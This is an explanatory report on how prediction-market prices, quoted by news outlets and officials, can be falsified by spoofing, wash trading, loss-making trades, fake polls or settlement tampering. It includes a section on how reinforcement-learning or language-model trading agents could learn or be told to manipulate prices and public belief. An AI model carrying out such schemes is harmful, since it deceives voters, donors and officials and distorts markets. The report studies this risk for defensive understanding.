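# AI trading agents and the manipulation of market prices that people read as forecasts

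## How a market price becomes a forecast, and how it can be falsified

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. US law calls these event contracts, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates them. Because the payment depends only on whether the event happens, people read the price as the event's probability, and news outlets quote it next to opinion polls. The two leading platforms are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs a US app and a larger overseas site where people trade anonymously in cryptocurrency. Their combined monthly volume rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sports, according to the Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). Elections attract far less money than sports but raise much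 more concern, and shortly before the US midterms of November 2026, The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reported experts' warnings that live odds in news coverage could cause confusion.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins is trading at 40 cents. One buyer places a large order, and the price rises to 55 cents. An hour later, a news site reports that the candidate is now the favourite, with a 55% chance of winning. No new poll has come out and no rival has withdrawn. The price rose because of one buyer's order, but readers of the story can't see that.

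Something close to this happened in California in early 2026, after Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, entered the race for governor. A Polymarket user called Fine-Tributary spent more than $44,000 on contracts that paid if Mahan won. The price rose to 96 cents while polls gave him about 4%, according to Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site. Other traders bet against him and the price fell, but the New York Post and the California Post ran stories about a surge of support. Prices and polls normally differ somewhat, since a poll measures a share of votes and a price measures a chance of winning. San José Spotlight reported that Mahan's odds once reached 13% in a $4 million betting pool at Kalshi while polls had him under 5%. That gap is plausible, but a price of 96 cents is much harder to justify for a candidate polling at about 4%.

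### Why people read the price as a probability

A binary contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor’s Race?* explains that odds of 70% mean a contract costs 70 cents. The price reflects traders' estimates of the odds because they trade on expected profit. A trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance values the contract at 50 cents, so at a price of 40 cents she buys, expecting to gain 10 cents on each one. A trader who puts the chance at 30% sells or, equivalently, buys the opposite contract at 60 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and it settles where the two balance.

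That resting point need not be the average of what the traders believe. The standard objection to reading it that way comes from Manski (2004), *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. Manski assumed that traders care only about expected profit, so each puts a whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced, and that budgets are unrelated to beliefs. The price then equals the fraction of traders who think the event is likelier than the price implies. At 40 cents, 40% of traders hold a belief above 0.40 and 60% hold one below it, but the price does not determine how far above or below. If the optimists are nearly certain and the pessimists are just under 0.40, the average belief is close to 0.64. If the optimists are barely above 0.40 and the pessimists rule the event out, it is close to 0.16. For a price π, the average can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². At 55 cents that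 range is about 0.30 to 0.80, so in Manski's model the price can jump from 40 to 55 with no change in the average belief.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that these wide bounds come from assuming that traders stake everything they have. They gave their traders logarithmic utility, a standard way to model caution, in which losing a tenth of one's wealth hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. At price π, a trader with wealth y and belief q then buys y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts. Demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price, so purchases and sales cancel exactly when the price equals the mean belief. Other degrees of risk aversion break this equality, though typically by no more than a percentage point when beliefs are moderately spread out. Reading the price as a probability is therefore a decent approximation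 in the middle of the scale but a weaker one near 0 and $1, where the price differs most from the mean belief.

Differences in wealth matter more for manipulation. If rich and poor traders hold different beliefs, the price in this model is an average of those beliefs, weighted by the money behind each. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this may make the price more accurate if people with a record of being right have grown richer. But a trader's money counts just as much without such a record. Suppose one trader buys as if the event were certain, whether or not she believes it, while everyone else thinks the chance is 40%. Under their formula, the price reaches 55 cents once her stake equals a third of everyone else's combined wealth.

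### How orders turn into a price

Kalshi and Polymarket both run an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose the cheapest offers to sell are 1,000 contracts at 41 cents, 2,000 at 45 and 5,000 at 50, and the next offer is at 55. A buyer who takes the first 8,000 contracts pays $3,810. If she then buys one contract at 55 cents, that becomes the last traded price, which may be the price the site displays.

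Some platforms use an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and moves it as people trade, so no human seller has to be present. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes a version that holds a stock of "yes" and "no" contracts and raises the price of whichever kind people are buying. With 600 "yes" and 400 "no" contracts in stock, the price of a "yes" is 40 cents, and a purchase of about $142 of "yes" contracts raises it to 55 cents.

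Market depth is how much money it takes to move a price by a given amount, and it varies widely. *When Predictions Become News* found that a trader would need a little over $30,000 to lift the price of JD Vance winning the next presidential election from 30 to 33 cents on Kalshi. The order book for the 2028 Ohio Senate race was so thin that a large move would have been cheap. Most order books are thin. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races and found that 87% had less than $10,000 in total volume. In 69% of those small markets that had live order books, $100 was enough to move the price by 5 cents or more. Volume is only a rough guide to depth, since it counts past trades rather than standing offers, but a market with hardly any volume seldom has many offers. In one Kalshi market with about $2,500 in trades,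 Kyle Langford, a candidate for governor of California, bet $100 on himself and asked his followers to join in. His odds rose from nothing to almost 20% for a time, according to *California Candidate For Governor Bets On Himself To Win*.

The last step is settlement, when the platform declares the outcome and pays out based on a source named in the contract. For an election, the source might be the certified count. It can also be much flimsier, such as a research institute's map, a blog post, or the price in another market. The contract pays according to what the source shows, even if the source is wrong.

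### Five ways to falsify a market

The most direct way to falsify a price is to buy at prices one believes are too high. These are real trades, and the buyer should expect to lose money on them. The 8,000 contracts above cost $3,810 and are worth $3,200 if the true chance is 40%. On October 23, 2012, a large order on the exchange Intrade raised Mitt Romney's price from a bit below 41 cents to nearly 49, and it quickly fell back. *When Predictions Become News* treats this as a likely attempt at manipulation, though nobody has confirmed who was behind it. According to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026), the Israeli newspaper Haaretz suspected a similar aim behind a Polymarket account's bet of about $40,000 that Benjamin Netanyahu would stay in office. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, told Levy (2026), in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*,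 that in a busy market the price will quickly recover and the manipulator will lose money. The company's favourite example is the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary. According to Kalshi, as reported in Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), a trader put more than a million dollars on the Republican Spencer Pratt and moved the odds for only nine seconds. Kalshi has an obvious interest in that story, and the race was heavily traded. The Mahan trade cost less than a twentieth as much and still got press coverage.

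Spoofing avoids most of the expense. A spoofer places orders she intends to cancel before anyone fills them, to give a false picture of supply or demand. If the price is 40 cents, she might bid for 20,000 contracts at 39 cents. Other traders see heavy demand, suspect that somebody knows something they don't, and raise their own bids. She then cancels hers. She risks someone selling to her before she cancels. Spoofing requires a visible list of orders, so it is impossible in a market that runs purely on an automated market maker.

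Wash trading means trading with oneself or with partners to fake activity. It mainly inflates volume, which makes an inactive market look busy, but in a thin order book it can also set the last traded price. If the best bid is 30 cents and the best offer is 60, someone with two accounts can trade a contract between them at 55 cents and make that the last traded price at almost no cost. Some wash trading has other purposes. CoinDesk (2024) reported that the wash trading observers alleged at Polymarket that year appeared to come from users who hoped to earn a future Polymarket token.

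Real trades at a loss, spoofing and wash trading are manipulation in the strict sense. In each case, someone trades or places orders to create a price that they do not believe reflects the available information. Spreading false information can move a price without such orders, because honest traders who believe the information will trade on it. In August 2026 a 21-year-old, Rahil Prakash, published fake polls under the name Median Strategies. Several news organisations reported them as real, and Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass shared one that favoured her. Many people assumed that he was trying to move the betting odds. Prakash denied placing any bets, and according to Michigan Public, Kalshi found no trades by him on those races. Kalshi also said that its markets barely reacted. If so, the traders were harder to fool than the news organisations, as the theory predicts, because traders lose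 money when they act on bad information.

The remaining way to falsify the forecast is to influence the outcome or the source used to settle the contract. The Nevada Independent describes an employee of the Institute for the Study of War, since fired, who secretly edited a map of the fighting in Ukraine to tilt a Polymarket contract. It also describes a Times of Israel correspondent who received death threats when $14 million in contracts depended on his short blog post. In 2024 Polymarket ran a side market that settled on the price in its main presidential market. Users alleged that wealthy traders were pushing the main price to collect a $4 million pot in the side market, according to Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* When a source is tampered with, the contract's price may accurately predict what the edited map will show and still mislead everyone who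 takes it for a prediction about the war.

### Trading agents and what makes one capital-rich

A trading agent is software that chooses its own trades. The oldest kind follows fixed rules, such as "buy whenever the price is 3 cents below the polling average". Bots that copy other people's bets are also of this kind. *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) describes how Polymarket's public ledger may let bots copy trades that look like insider trading. Such a bot would presumably copy a manipulator's false signal just as readily, adding more money to the manipulator's side of the market.

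Other agents use reinforcement learning, training in which software tries actions and repeats those that brought reward. (Q-learning, a simple and much-studied method, keeps a running score for each action in each situation.) Nobody has to write the strategy down, so an agent could learn to spoof because spoofing was profitable. But an agent rewarded only for trading profit has no reason to hold up a false price at a loss to influence public opinion. It would have a reason only if its reward included an outside incentive, a gain that comes from what others do after seeing the price.

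An agent run by a language model can read the news and a contract's settlement rules, take instructions in ordinary words, and send orders through a trading interface. If it can also post online, it can produce the fake poll as well as make the trade, so one program can use more of the five methods.

Whether an agent is capital-rich depends on the market it trades in. An agent with $5,000 would dominate Langford's market but barely move the price in Vance's. Traders call someone whose capital is large relative to the market a whale. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) found through simulations and a mathematical analysis that a whale shifts the price in proportion to its share of the market's total capital. Older markets kept that share small by rule. PredictIt, a US site, capped a trader's exposure at $3,500 per market as of 2025, whereas Kalshi announced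 in 2024 that it could take single trades of up to $100 million. Unlike a rich person, software can also watch thousands of thin markets at once and spend $100 in each, though people may not read the prices in those markets.

### What an AI agent would need

To manufacture a belief through a market price, an AI agent would need all of the following.

1. People act on the price. Reporters, voters, donors or officials have to see the number and think or do something different because of it.
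2. Somebody gains from that reaction, by enough to cover the trading losses, and the trades can pass for honest conviction.
3. The agent can create the false price and keep it up long enough to matter, at a bearable cost. Nine seconds is probably too short, though a screenshot lasts longer.
4. The agent can carry out the strategy, either on instruction or because it learned that the strategy pays.
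5. The law does not stop it. That covers the rules against manipulation, which often turn on a trader's intent, and the rules on which contracts a platform may offer.
6. The design of the market does not make the false price too expensive or too brief.
7. The scheme still works when many of the other traders are AI agents too, since these might correct a false price within moments or might follow it.

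## Who acts on market prices: the press, the public and officials

The New York Post and the California Post reported Matt Mahan's inflated price on their own initiative. Larger news organisations now show market prices under contract, so a price can reach a large audience without a reporter choosing to cover it.

### Where the prices appear

CNN and the business channel CNBC signed agreements with Kalshi in December 2025. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) reported that CNN would run the prices in a live ticker and that its chief data analyst, Harry Enten, would use them on air. CNN's agreement covers politics, news, culture and weather. Its journalists can also use the data for analysis and fact-checking, although a price is evidence only of what traders expect. CNN pays nothing for the data. According to a New Yorker report cited in *CNN Begins Showing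 Gambling Odds On News Under Kalshi Partnership*, Kalshi pays CNN.

CBS News followed on September 30, 2026, five weeks before the midterms, when it said it would show live Kalshi prices alongside its own polling in its election coverage (Sataua, 2026, *Most Americans oppose election betting*). CBS calls Kalshi its "prediction market sponsor" (Zhang, 2026, *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage*). CBS News and CNN have had the same owner, Skydance, since October 6.

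Polymarket has a partnership with Yahoo Finance, according to Peña Gholam in *Kalshi Becomes CNN’s Prediction Market Partner as Polymarket Relaunches in the US*. The social network X named Polymarket its official prediction market partner in June 2025, and in November 2025 Google announced that Google Finance would show odds from Kalshi and Polymarket. Chatbots and AI search engines now also give users market percentages, according to Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana in *Prediction markets allow the powerful to buy truth*.

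CNN and CNBC often report Kalshi's prices. Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news*, counted at least 115 CNN segments on Kalshi odds between December and early July, or nearly four a week. They also found 58 CNBC articles that did little more than report a Kalshi price. In one, from June 2, CNBC reported that traders expected Karen Bass and Spencer Pratt to reach the runoff for mayor of Los Angeles, but Pratt did not reach it. CNBC owns a small stake in Kalshi and earns money when its viewers become Kalshi customers. It left this out of at least 22 pieces about the company.

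Such a network has a reason to show prices often and little reason to emphasize that few people may have set them. On January 7, 2026, Enten told viewers that the odds of the United States buying part of Greenland during Trump's term had tripled in less than a week, from 12% to 36%. Another Kalshi contract, on acquiring part of Greenland by any means, stood at 43%. His co-host, John Berman, said this meant that "a lot of people made bets". Berman couldn't have known that, because Kalshi doesn't publish the number of traders. That month Fox Business put a similar price in a headline, *Kalshi traders see a 42% chance of a Greenland deal*. The article reported that people had wagered about $3.6 million in that market.

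Polymarket's public ledger lets anyone count the accounts trading in a market, and the counts for election markets are low. Sataua cites an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, which found that four fifths of Polymarket's markets on the 2026 congressional races had fewer than 100 accounts trading, and that the top 1% of accounts generated 68% of the trading volume.

### What a displayed probability does to readers

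People who see market odds on television do not necessarily believe them. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,506 American adults, taken in the days after the CBS announcement, found that three quarters regard prediction-market trading as gambling and only 7% have bet money that way. Kalshi called the poll biased. In an earlier Ipsos poll, from March, 21% said they were very or somewhat familiar with prediction markets. Most viewers therefore see these odds without knowing how traders produce them, which could lead them to ignore the odds or to accept them as they would a weather forecast.

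The best-known experiments on this used statistical election forecasts, which have the same form as a market price. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed some people a candidate's projected share of the vote and others the candidate's chance of winning the same kind of race. People who saw the chance of winning became more certain of the outcome, and many confused the two figures. This matters because a small lead in votes can mean a large lead in probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote, with a typical error of 2 points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 84%. A reader who mistakes that 84% for a share of the vote will think a close race is a landslide.

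Westwood and colleagues also had people play a game in which voting cost a little money and each player gained if her side won. Players voted less when the stated probability was lopsided, whereas projected vote shares had no clear effect. In survey data, they also found that people who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report having voted. The finding about turnout is much less firm than the one about certainty, because a game with small stakes leaves out duty, habit and party loyalty, which bring many people to the polls, and people who expect a decisive result may differ from others in many ways.

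Even if the turnout effect is real, it could work against a manipulator. Someone who buys a candidate's contracts to make her look unbeatable may persuade her supporters to stay at home. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) gives two suggestive cases. Betting markets put the chance of Britain staying in the European Union at about 75% on the day of the 2016 referendum, and forecasts that October gave Hillary Clinton an 84–90% chance of becoming president. Both favoured the side that lost. Overconfidence may have kept some of that side's supporters at home, but too many other things influenced both votes to tell.

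Market odds may also affect people differently from statistical forecasts. Enten often reminds viewers that traders "put their money where their mouth is", which might make a price more persuasive than a model, but the association with gambling might make it less so. Researchers could easily design a direct test. They would show two groups the same 70% probability, tell one group that it comes from a statistical model and the other that it comes from a market, and compare what the groups believe and do. Without that comparison, it is only an inference that Westwood and colleagues' results apply to Kalshi's odds. Observational data do not answer the question, because voters, donors and reporters see polls, debates and market prices all at once. Nechepurenko acknowledges that researchers do not yet have a way to isolate the effect of the prices, and that its size is unknown.

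### The Federal Reserve's interest

A small change in a forecast can have a large effect on some of the decisions officials make, even though they have staff to check the numbers and may be harder to mislead than television viewers.

The clearest evidence of official interest is a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* by Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026). Diercks works at the Federal Reserve Board, while Katz and Wright are at universities. They studied Kalshi's contracts on inflation, unemployment, growth and the Fed's interest-rate decisions, and proposed that policymakers could use the prices mainly to help set interest rates and to check whether the public has understood the Fed's statements. In the summer of 2025, for example, the price of a July rate cut rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell after a strong employment report.

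The prices of a set of Kalshi contracts give a probability for each range of outcomes. If a contract that pays $1 when the interest rate ends above 4% costs 40 cents, and one that pays $1 when it ends above 4.25% costs 22 cents, traders put the chance of a rate between the two at 18%. Diercks and colleagues repeat this subtraction for every level on offer. They know of no other market that provides such probabilities for growth, core inflation and unemployment.

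By the day of each Fed meeting since 2022, Kalshi traders had correctly picked the Fed's decision as the most likely outcome. Futures contracts, the usual source for such forecasts, had small errors, and most of the difference between them and Kalshi came from the September 2024 meeting. Kalshi's median forecast for headline inflation had an average error of 0.063 percentage points, against 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists. The two did not differ significantly in accuracy on core inflation or unemployment.

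The prices have been accurate so far, but this record doesn't show how accurate they would be if someone had a reason to distort them. One part of the method looks vulnerable. Contracts on unlikely outcomes, such as very high inflation, provide some of the information that officials cannot easily get elsewhere, but they often have little trading and are the cheapest to move. When nobody trades one on a given day, Diercks and colleagues carry over its last price. A single odd trade could thus remain in the estimate until someone trades again, although building the distribution outward from the most likely outcome limits the damage. If a buyer raised the 22-cent contract in the example to 30 cents, the estimated chance of a rate above 4.25% would rise by 8 points, and the chance of a rate between 4% and 4.25% would fall from 18% to 10%.

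The paper is a proposal that gives only its authors' views. It does not show that the Fed has ever changed a decision because of a Kalshi price. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in 2026, wants to modernise its data sources. In June, *Will Warsh utilise prediction markets as research tool in Fed data overhaul?* (Marquez, 2026), an article in the gambling trade press, speculated that prediction markets could be among them.

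### When a decision depends on the price

Economists have studied such feedback for decades, mostly in the stock market. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) reviewed this work in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*. Managers, lenders and regulators learn from share prices because traders collectively know things that insiders don't. If a company's share price falls after it announces a takeover, its managers may respond by dropping the deal. The price then affects the company's value as well as reflecting it.

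Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, showed that this learning can give an uninformed trader a reason to sell. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a company's existing business is worth $100 a share. The company is considering a factory that would add $30 a share if demand is strong and lose $20 if demand is weak. At even odds the factory adds $5 on average, so the manager plans to build it, and the shares trade at $105. If the chance of strong demand were below 40%, the factory would lose money on average and the manager would cancel it.

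A trader with no information about demand now borrows 1,000 shares and sells them, planning to buy them back later. Other investors can't tell whether she knows something, and their own orders partly hide hers, so the price falls only gradually and she gets $104 a share on average. The manager sees the fall and thinks somebody may have learned that demand is weak. He lowers his estimate of the chance of strong demand from 50% to 35% and cancels the factory. The shares are now worth $100 each. She sold them for $104,000 and buys them back for $100,000, making $4,000, while the other shareholders lose a factory that was worth $5 a share on average.

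The manager's response is reasonable. Some sellers do have bad news, so a falling price is, on average, a reason for caution. If he ignored the price, he would build the factory, the shares would stay worth $105 on average, and the trader would lose about $1,000.

Buying wouldn't earn her a similar profit. If she bought 1,000 shares at an average of $106, the higher price would only confirm the manager's plan, and she would own shares worth $105. If he had been planning not to build, a rising price might have led him to build a bad factory, reducing the value of her new shares. In Goldstein and Guembel's model, trading without information is therefore profitable only for sellers. The profit from selling also depends on surprise. If everyone knew at her first sale that the manager would cancel, the price would drop to $100 at once and she would gain nothing.

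This result changes in prediction markets because an event contract pays according to what happens, good or bad, whereas a share's value rises with good decisions. Take a contract that pays if a candidate wins her party's nomination. If a higher price attracts donors and their money improves her chances, a trader whose buying raised the price can profit. The feedback could therefore reward manipulative buying as well as manipulative selling.

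This also means that more kinds of trading agents might manipulate prices. In the factory example, the trader needs no outside incentive because the manager's reaction makes the trade itself profitable. Software rewarded only for trading profit could therefore have an incentive to distort a price, as long as someone acts on that price before the software closes its position.

A decision maker can also spoil a forecast by following it too closely, even without any manipulation. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) analyses this problem. Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 2% and relies entirely on private forecasts. The forecasters learn that rising energy costs will push inflation to 4% unless the bank raises interest rates. No forecast they give will be right once the bank has reacted to it. If they predict 4%, the bank raises rates and inflation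 comes in at 2%. If they allow for the bank's response and predict 2%, the bank sees no reason to raise rates and inflation reaches 4%. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank can learn from outside forecasts but still needs its own information and its own model of the economy.

That advice also helps defend against manipulation, since officials with their own model can notice a price that nothing else explains. It is harder to apply to contracts on the Fed's own decisions. If rate-setters were evenly split and didn't want to surprise the markets, they might cut rates because a trader had pushed the market's estimate of the chance of a cut up to 90%, and the manipulated forecast would then come true.

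### A number that works without being believed

In all of these cases, somebody learns from the price or thinks they do. Nechepurenko, a researcher at a company in Dubai, argues that a price can change behaviour even if few people believe it. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on focal points, which are options people choose because they expect others to do the same.

Suppose ten donors like the same candidate, but each will give only if she expects at least five of the others to give. None of them expects this, so nobody gives. Then CNN reports that the candidate's chance of winning has risen to 55%. Even if every donor privately thinks the number is worthless, all ten will give if each believes that at least five of the others take it seriously. A confidential memo with the same figure would have had no effect, because no donor would have known that the others had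 seen it. Goodell Ugalde (2026), in *How Markets Price Reality*, makes a related point by quoting Keynes's description of investors as "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

Nechepurenko expects the effect to be strongest when people are unsure what others will do, when the price move lasts, and when no rival signal such as a good poll is available. He also expects donors, party leaders and journalists to respond far more than ordinary voters. That makes sense, since donors' decisions depend much more on what other donors do than voters' decisions depend on other voters. If he is right, a manipulator may need to reach only a few hundred people.

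His main example is Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump on June 27, 2024. Polymarket's price for Biden leaving the race rose from about 19% before the debate to roughly 50% the next day, and he withdrew in July. Donors and party leaders may have taken the price as a sign that others were ready to abandon him. But they had also watched the debate, and might well have abandoned him even if Polymarket had not existed.

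Nechepurenko proposes an index to predict which price moves will influence people. It multiplies three numbers, which measure whether the price keeps drifting in one direction, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely positions are spread among traders. After the debate, Trump's price on Polymarket jumped by 11 cents but was only 2 cents above its starting level four hours later, which gives an index of about 0.15. After a gunman tried to kill Trump that July, the price rose by a similar amount and stayed there, which gives about 0.68. Both values are rough estimates, and he assumed that positions were moderately concentrated because he had no figures for this. He also didn't measure how donors or journalists responded, so the index is untested as a predictor of influence.

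It would also be easy to fool. A manipulator could buy steadily for several hours through ten accounts of equal size that together do nearly all the trading. The price would drift upward (say 1.2 on the first measure), the trading would be almost entirely one-sided (0.9), and positions would look reasonably spread out (0.9). The product, 0.97, is well above the score for the assassination attempt. Steady buying through several accounts resembles a real change of opinion, and a party official looking at the price chart would have no better way to tell them apart.

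The timing may favour manipulators as well. Nechepurenko uses data from Tsang and Yang to show that Polymarket's 2024 presidential market was more than ten times easier to move in early summer than in October. He estimates that the press and political insiders paid most attention to it in that early period. His measure of attention is crude, but the pattern is plausible for other races, because donors and party leaders choose whom to back early in a race, when there are few good polls and few traders.

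Disagreement between platforms makes it harder to sway donors by manipulating a price. If Kalshi shows 55% and Polymarket shows 42%, donors can't be sure which number other donors are watching. A study by Ng and colleagues, which Nechepurenko cites, found lasting price gaps between the platforms in 2024 and found that Polymarket's prices tended to move before Kalshi's. So a trade on Polymarket's anonymous overseas site might eventually change the Kalshi number on CNN's ticker. But Polymarket may have led only because its traders reacted faster to real news, in which case Kalshi's traders would have less reason to follow a manipulated price.

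### Distrust as a second harm

People who know that a price might be false may stop using it even when it is accurate. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan tested this in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* with an experiment in which participants acting as managers could base decisions on market prices. When the market contained manipulators, the managers underused the information still in the prices. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies when nobody was manipulating the market.

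Ignoring a market because it might be manipulated can reduce accuracy more than the manipulation does. Suppose a manager has to judge whether a project is good or bad, with even odds beforehand, and an honest market is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that in a quarter of cases a manipulator makes the market point to "good" regardless of the truth. A manager who follows the market will still be right 72.5% of the time, while one who ignores it and guesses will be right half the time. In this example, manipulation lowers accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and ignoring the market lowers it by another 22.5. If there is no manipulator, ignoring the market lowers accuracy by 30 points.

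The managers in the experiment had to decide how far to trust a price, but many television viewers may never consider the question. Distrust is therefore more likely among officials and professional investors, who have the most use for accurate prices. People could also come to distrust the news organisations that quote the odds. University researchers warned that deals with prediction markets could further erode public trust in journalism, as Keys (2026) reported in *Researchers*.

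A manipulator's aim can be to make people distrust a market. A foreign government that wanted to keep people from having a reliable election forecast could make a few clumsy trades and let reporters find them. It would not need to hold the price at a false level for weeks. The distrust would also hurt honest traders with unusual opinions, because a large bet against the polls looks much the same whether or not the trader believes in it.

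## Trading to change beliefs: how to tell it from honest conviction

A trader who pays far more for a candidate's contracts than the polls seem to justify may be trying to mislead the public, or she may just think the polls are wrong. A price chart can't show which, because the difference is in what she expects to gain.

### A definition

Belief-directed manipulation is making a trade that the trader expects to lose money on, in order to gain from what other people do after seeing the price. A trader who buys n contracts at an average price p, and believes the event has probability q, expects to lose n(p − q). She makes the trade because she expects a larger gain outside the market. If she thinks the chance is 40% and pays $3,810 for 8,000 contracts, as in the earlier example, she expects to lose $610. If she also expects the higher price to bring her campaign $5,000 in donations, she expects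 to come out $4,390 ahead. She would not make this trade if nobody outside the market could see the price.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, use a wider term, "speculative attack", for any trade that is not based on fundamentals and is meant to change prices. The term includes manipulation for trading profit. For example, someone who buys until the price rises from 40 to 55 cents, then sells to latecomers at 52, profits inside the market and has to fool only other traders. A gain in a different market, however, counts as an outside incentive. In 1916, stories circulated that a financial agent with no party ties was manipulating the presidential odds to influence asset prices. If they were true, he stood to profit from investors who believed the odds.

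Hedgers may also accept an expected loss. A wind farm owner who would lose $1 million if a certain candidate won might pay 45 cents for contracts on that candidate that she thinks are worth 40, much as people buy fire insurance. She would buy them whether or not anybody saw the price, and a rising price only makes her hedge more expensive. According to *Different Markets* (2026), a law paper, prediction markets have so far had too little liquidity for hedging, so people use ordinary options and futures instead. Hedging is therefore an unlikely explanation for a big purchase in a thin market.

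A sincere believer expects to make money, even if the belief is foolish. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied every transaction in Intrade's 2012 presidential market and found that 87% of those who traded the two main candidates never switched sides. Buying only one candidate, whatever the news, is therefore normal behaviour. They also note that some people may enjoy owning their candidate's contracts, and that these people trade exactly like people with extreme beliefs.

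A candidate may bet on herself both because she expects to win and because she wants the publicity. In principle, the formula from Wolfers and Zitzewitz can separate these motives. Under that formula, a trader with $100,000 who puts the chance of a win at 50% should buy about 41,700 contracts at 40 cents. If she buys 80,000, something else must explain the rest. But outsiders know neither her belief nor her wealth, and she may be less cautious than the formula assumes.

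### Parties that bet on themselves

Rhode and Strumpf (2008) report in *Historical Political Futures Markets* that supporters of a candidate in the early United States offered public bets on him as a standard part of the campaign. While running for governor of New York in 1828, Martin Van Buren told an associate to bet on Kentucky, Indiana and Illinois and added, "don't forget to bet all you can." In 1834 his son John and a friend recorded more than a hundred election bets, worth $12,000 to $15,000, or roughly $290,000 to $360,000 in 2008 money. These examples don't establish a motive, because a man who was sure of those three states would have written the same letter as one who wanted his party to look confident.

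New York had a large organised election betting market between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 people wagered the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Around 1900 newspapers printed bettors' names and stakes, so a large bet advertised the bettor's confidence as well as shifting the odds. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a special fund for betting. One of its leaders, Richard Croker, made well-publicised bets on William Jennings Bryan in 1900 against his own preferences. This comes close to a documented case of betting for show, although Croker may have cared more about appearing loyal than about the odds.

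Rhode and Strumpf found 46 public accusations of manipulation in these markets. Nineteen alleged that someone had bet to move the odds away from their proper level. The other 27 alleged either wash bets, which confederates made with each other at false odds, or bluffs, which were offers that the bettor withdrew when someone accepted. The bluff, called the old Tammany trick, was a forerunner of spoofing.

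In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 cents around an alleged Republican attack and recovered the next day. It rose by about 12 cents around an alleged Democratic attack and fell back sharply on the second day. When Rhode and Strumpf added state and city races, the rise after Democratic attacks was smaller, but part of it remained after five days. Wash bets and bluffs had little or no effect on prices. All of these cases are accusations, and some of the price moves may have been responses to real news.

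Rasooly and Rozzi cite a study by Hansen and colleagues of an attempt to manipulate prediction markets during the 1999 Berlin state elections. They regard such studies as proof that many people have tried to manipulate prices, but as weak evidence of how well it works, because nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise. If a party's price rises by 3 points in a week when its supporters are buying and its campaign is also going well, nobody can tell from the market data how much of the rise each caused. Experimenters avoid this problem by placing random trades themselves, and their results provide evidence about how long a false price lasts.

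### Suspicious trades with an unknown purpose

On October 15, 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 within minutes on the exchange TradeSports, where 100 means certainty. TradeSports confirmed that a single investor had caused the fall, and the price returned to its normal range about five minutes after the selling began. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the investor put in $20,000 and would have lost more than a tenth of it by buying the contracts back immediately. The Wall Street Journal covered the episode, and a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000. An investor who wanted a good price would have sold more slowly, so the speed of the selling is evidence against an ordinary sale. But Rhode and Strumpf do not know the investor's motive.

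In 2008 John McCain's price on Intrade jumped several times, including during a presidential debate. The Wall Street Journal's *Political Exchange* (2008) reported that prices on the rival exchange Betfair and elsewhere did not follow. Intrade investigated, and its chief executive, Delaney (2008), traced the moves mainly to one institutional member, which he believed was using the market "to manage certain risks". A press report reposted on Daily Kos (2008) put the sum at hundreds of thousands of dollars and took the repeated losses as a sign that the investor had no financial motive. But losses are also what one would expect from insurance. Betfair's prices had not jumped, so the member seems to have paid more for its insurance than it needed to, which is a stronger objection to the hedging explanation. Intrade also had an interest in finding an innocent explanation.

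### Two large Republican bets

The best-documented suspected manipulator is an anonymous Intrade trader whom Rothschild and Sethi call Trader B. This trader bought contracts on Mitt Romney and sold contracts on Barack Obama until Election Day 2012, and lost $6.9 million. In the last two weeks, Trader B supplied a third of all the money bet on Romney.

On the afternoon of Election Day, the order book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents per dollar of payout, far more than the number on offer, and matching offers to sell Obama contracts at 70 to 71 cents. For several hours, these orders kept Romney's price from falling and Obama's from rising, while Obama's price climbed on Betfair. Trader B spent more than $375,000 in the 90 minutes after 7:30 p.m. He stopped at about 9 p.m., as the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting, and Obama's price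 jumped to match Betfair's.

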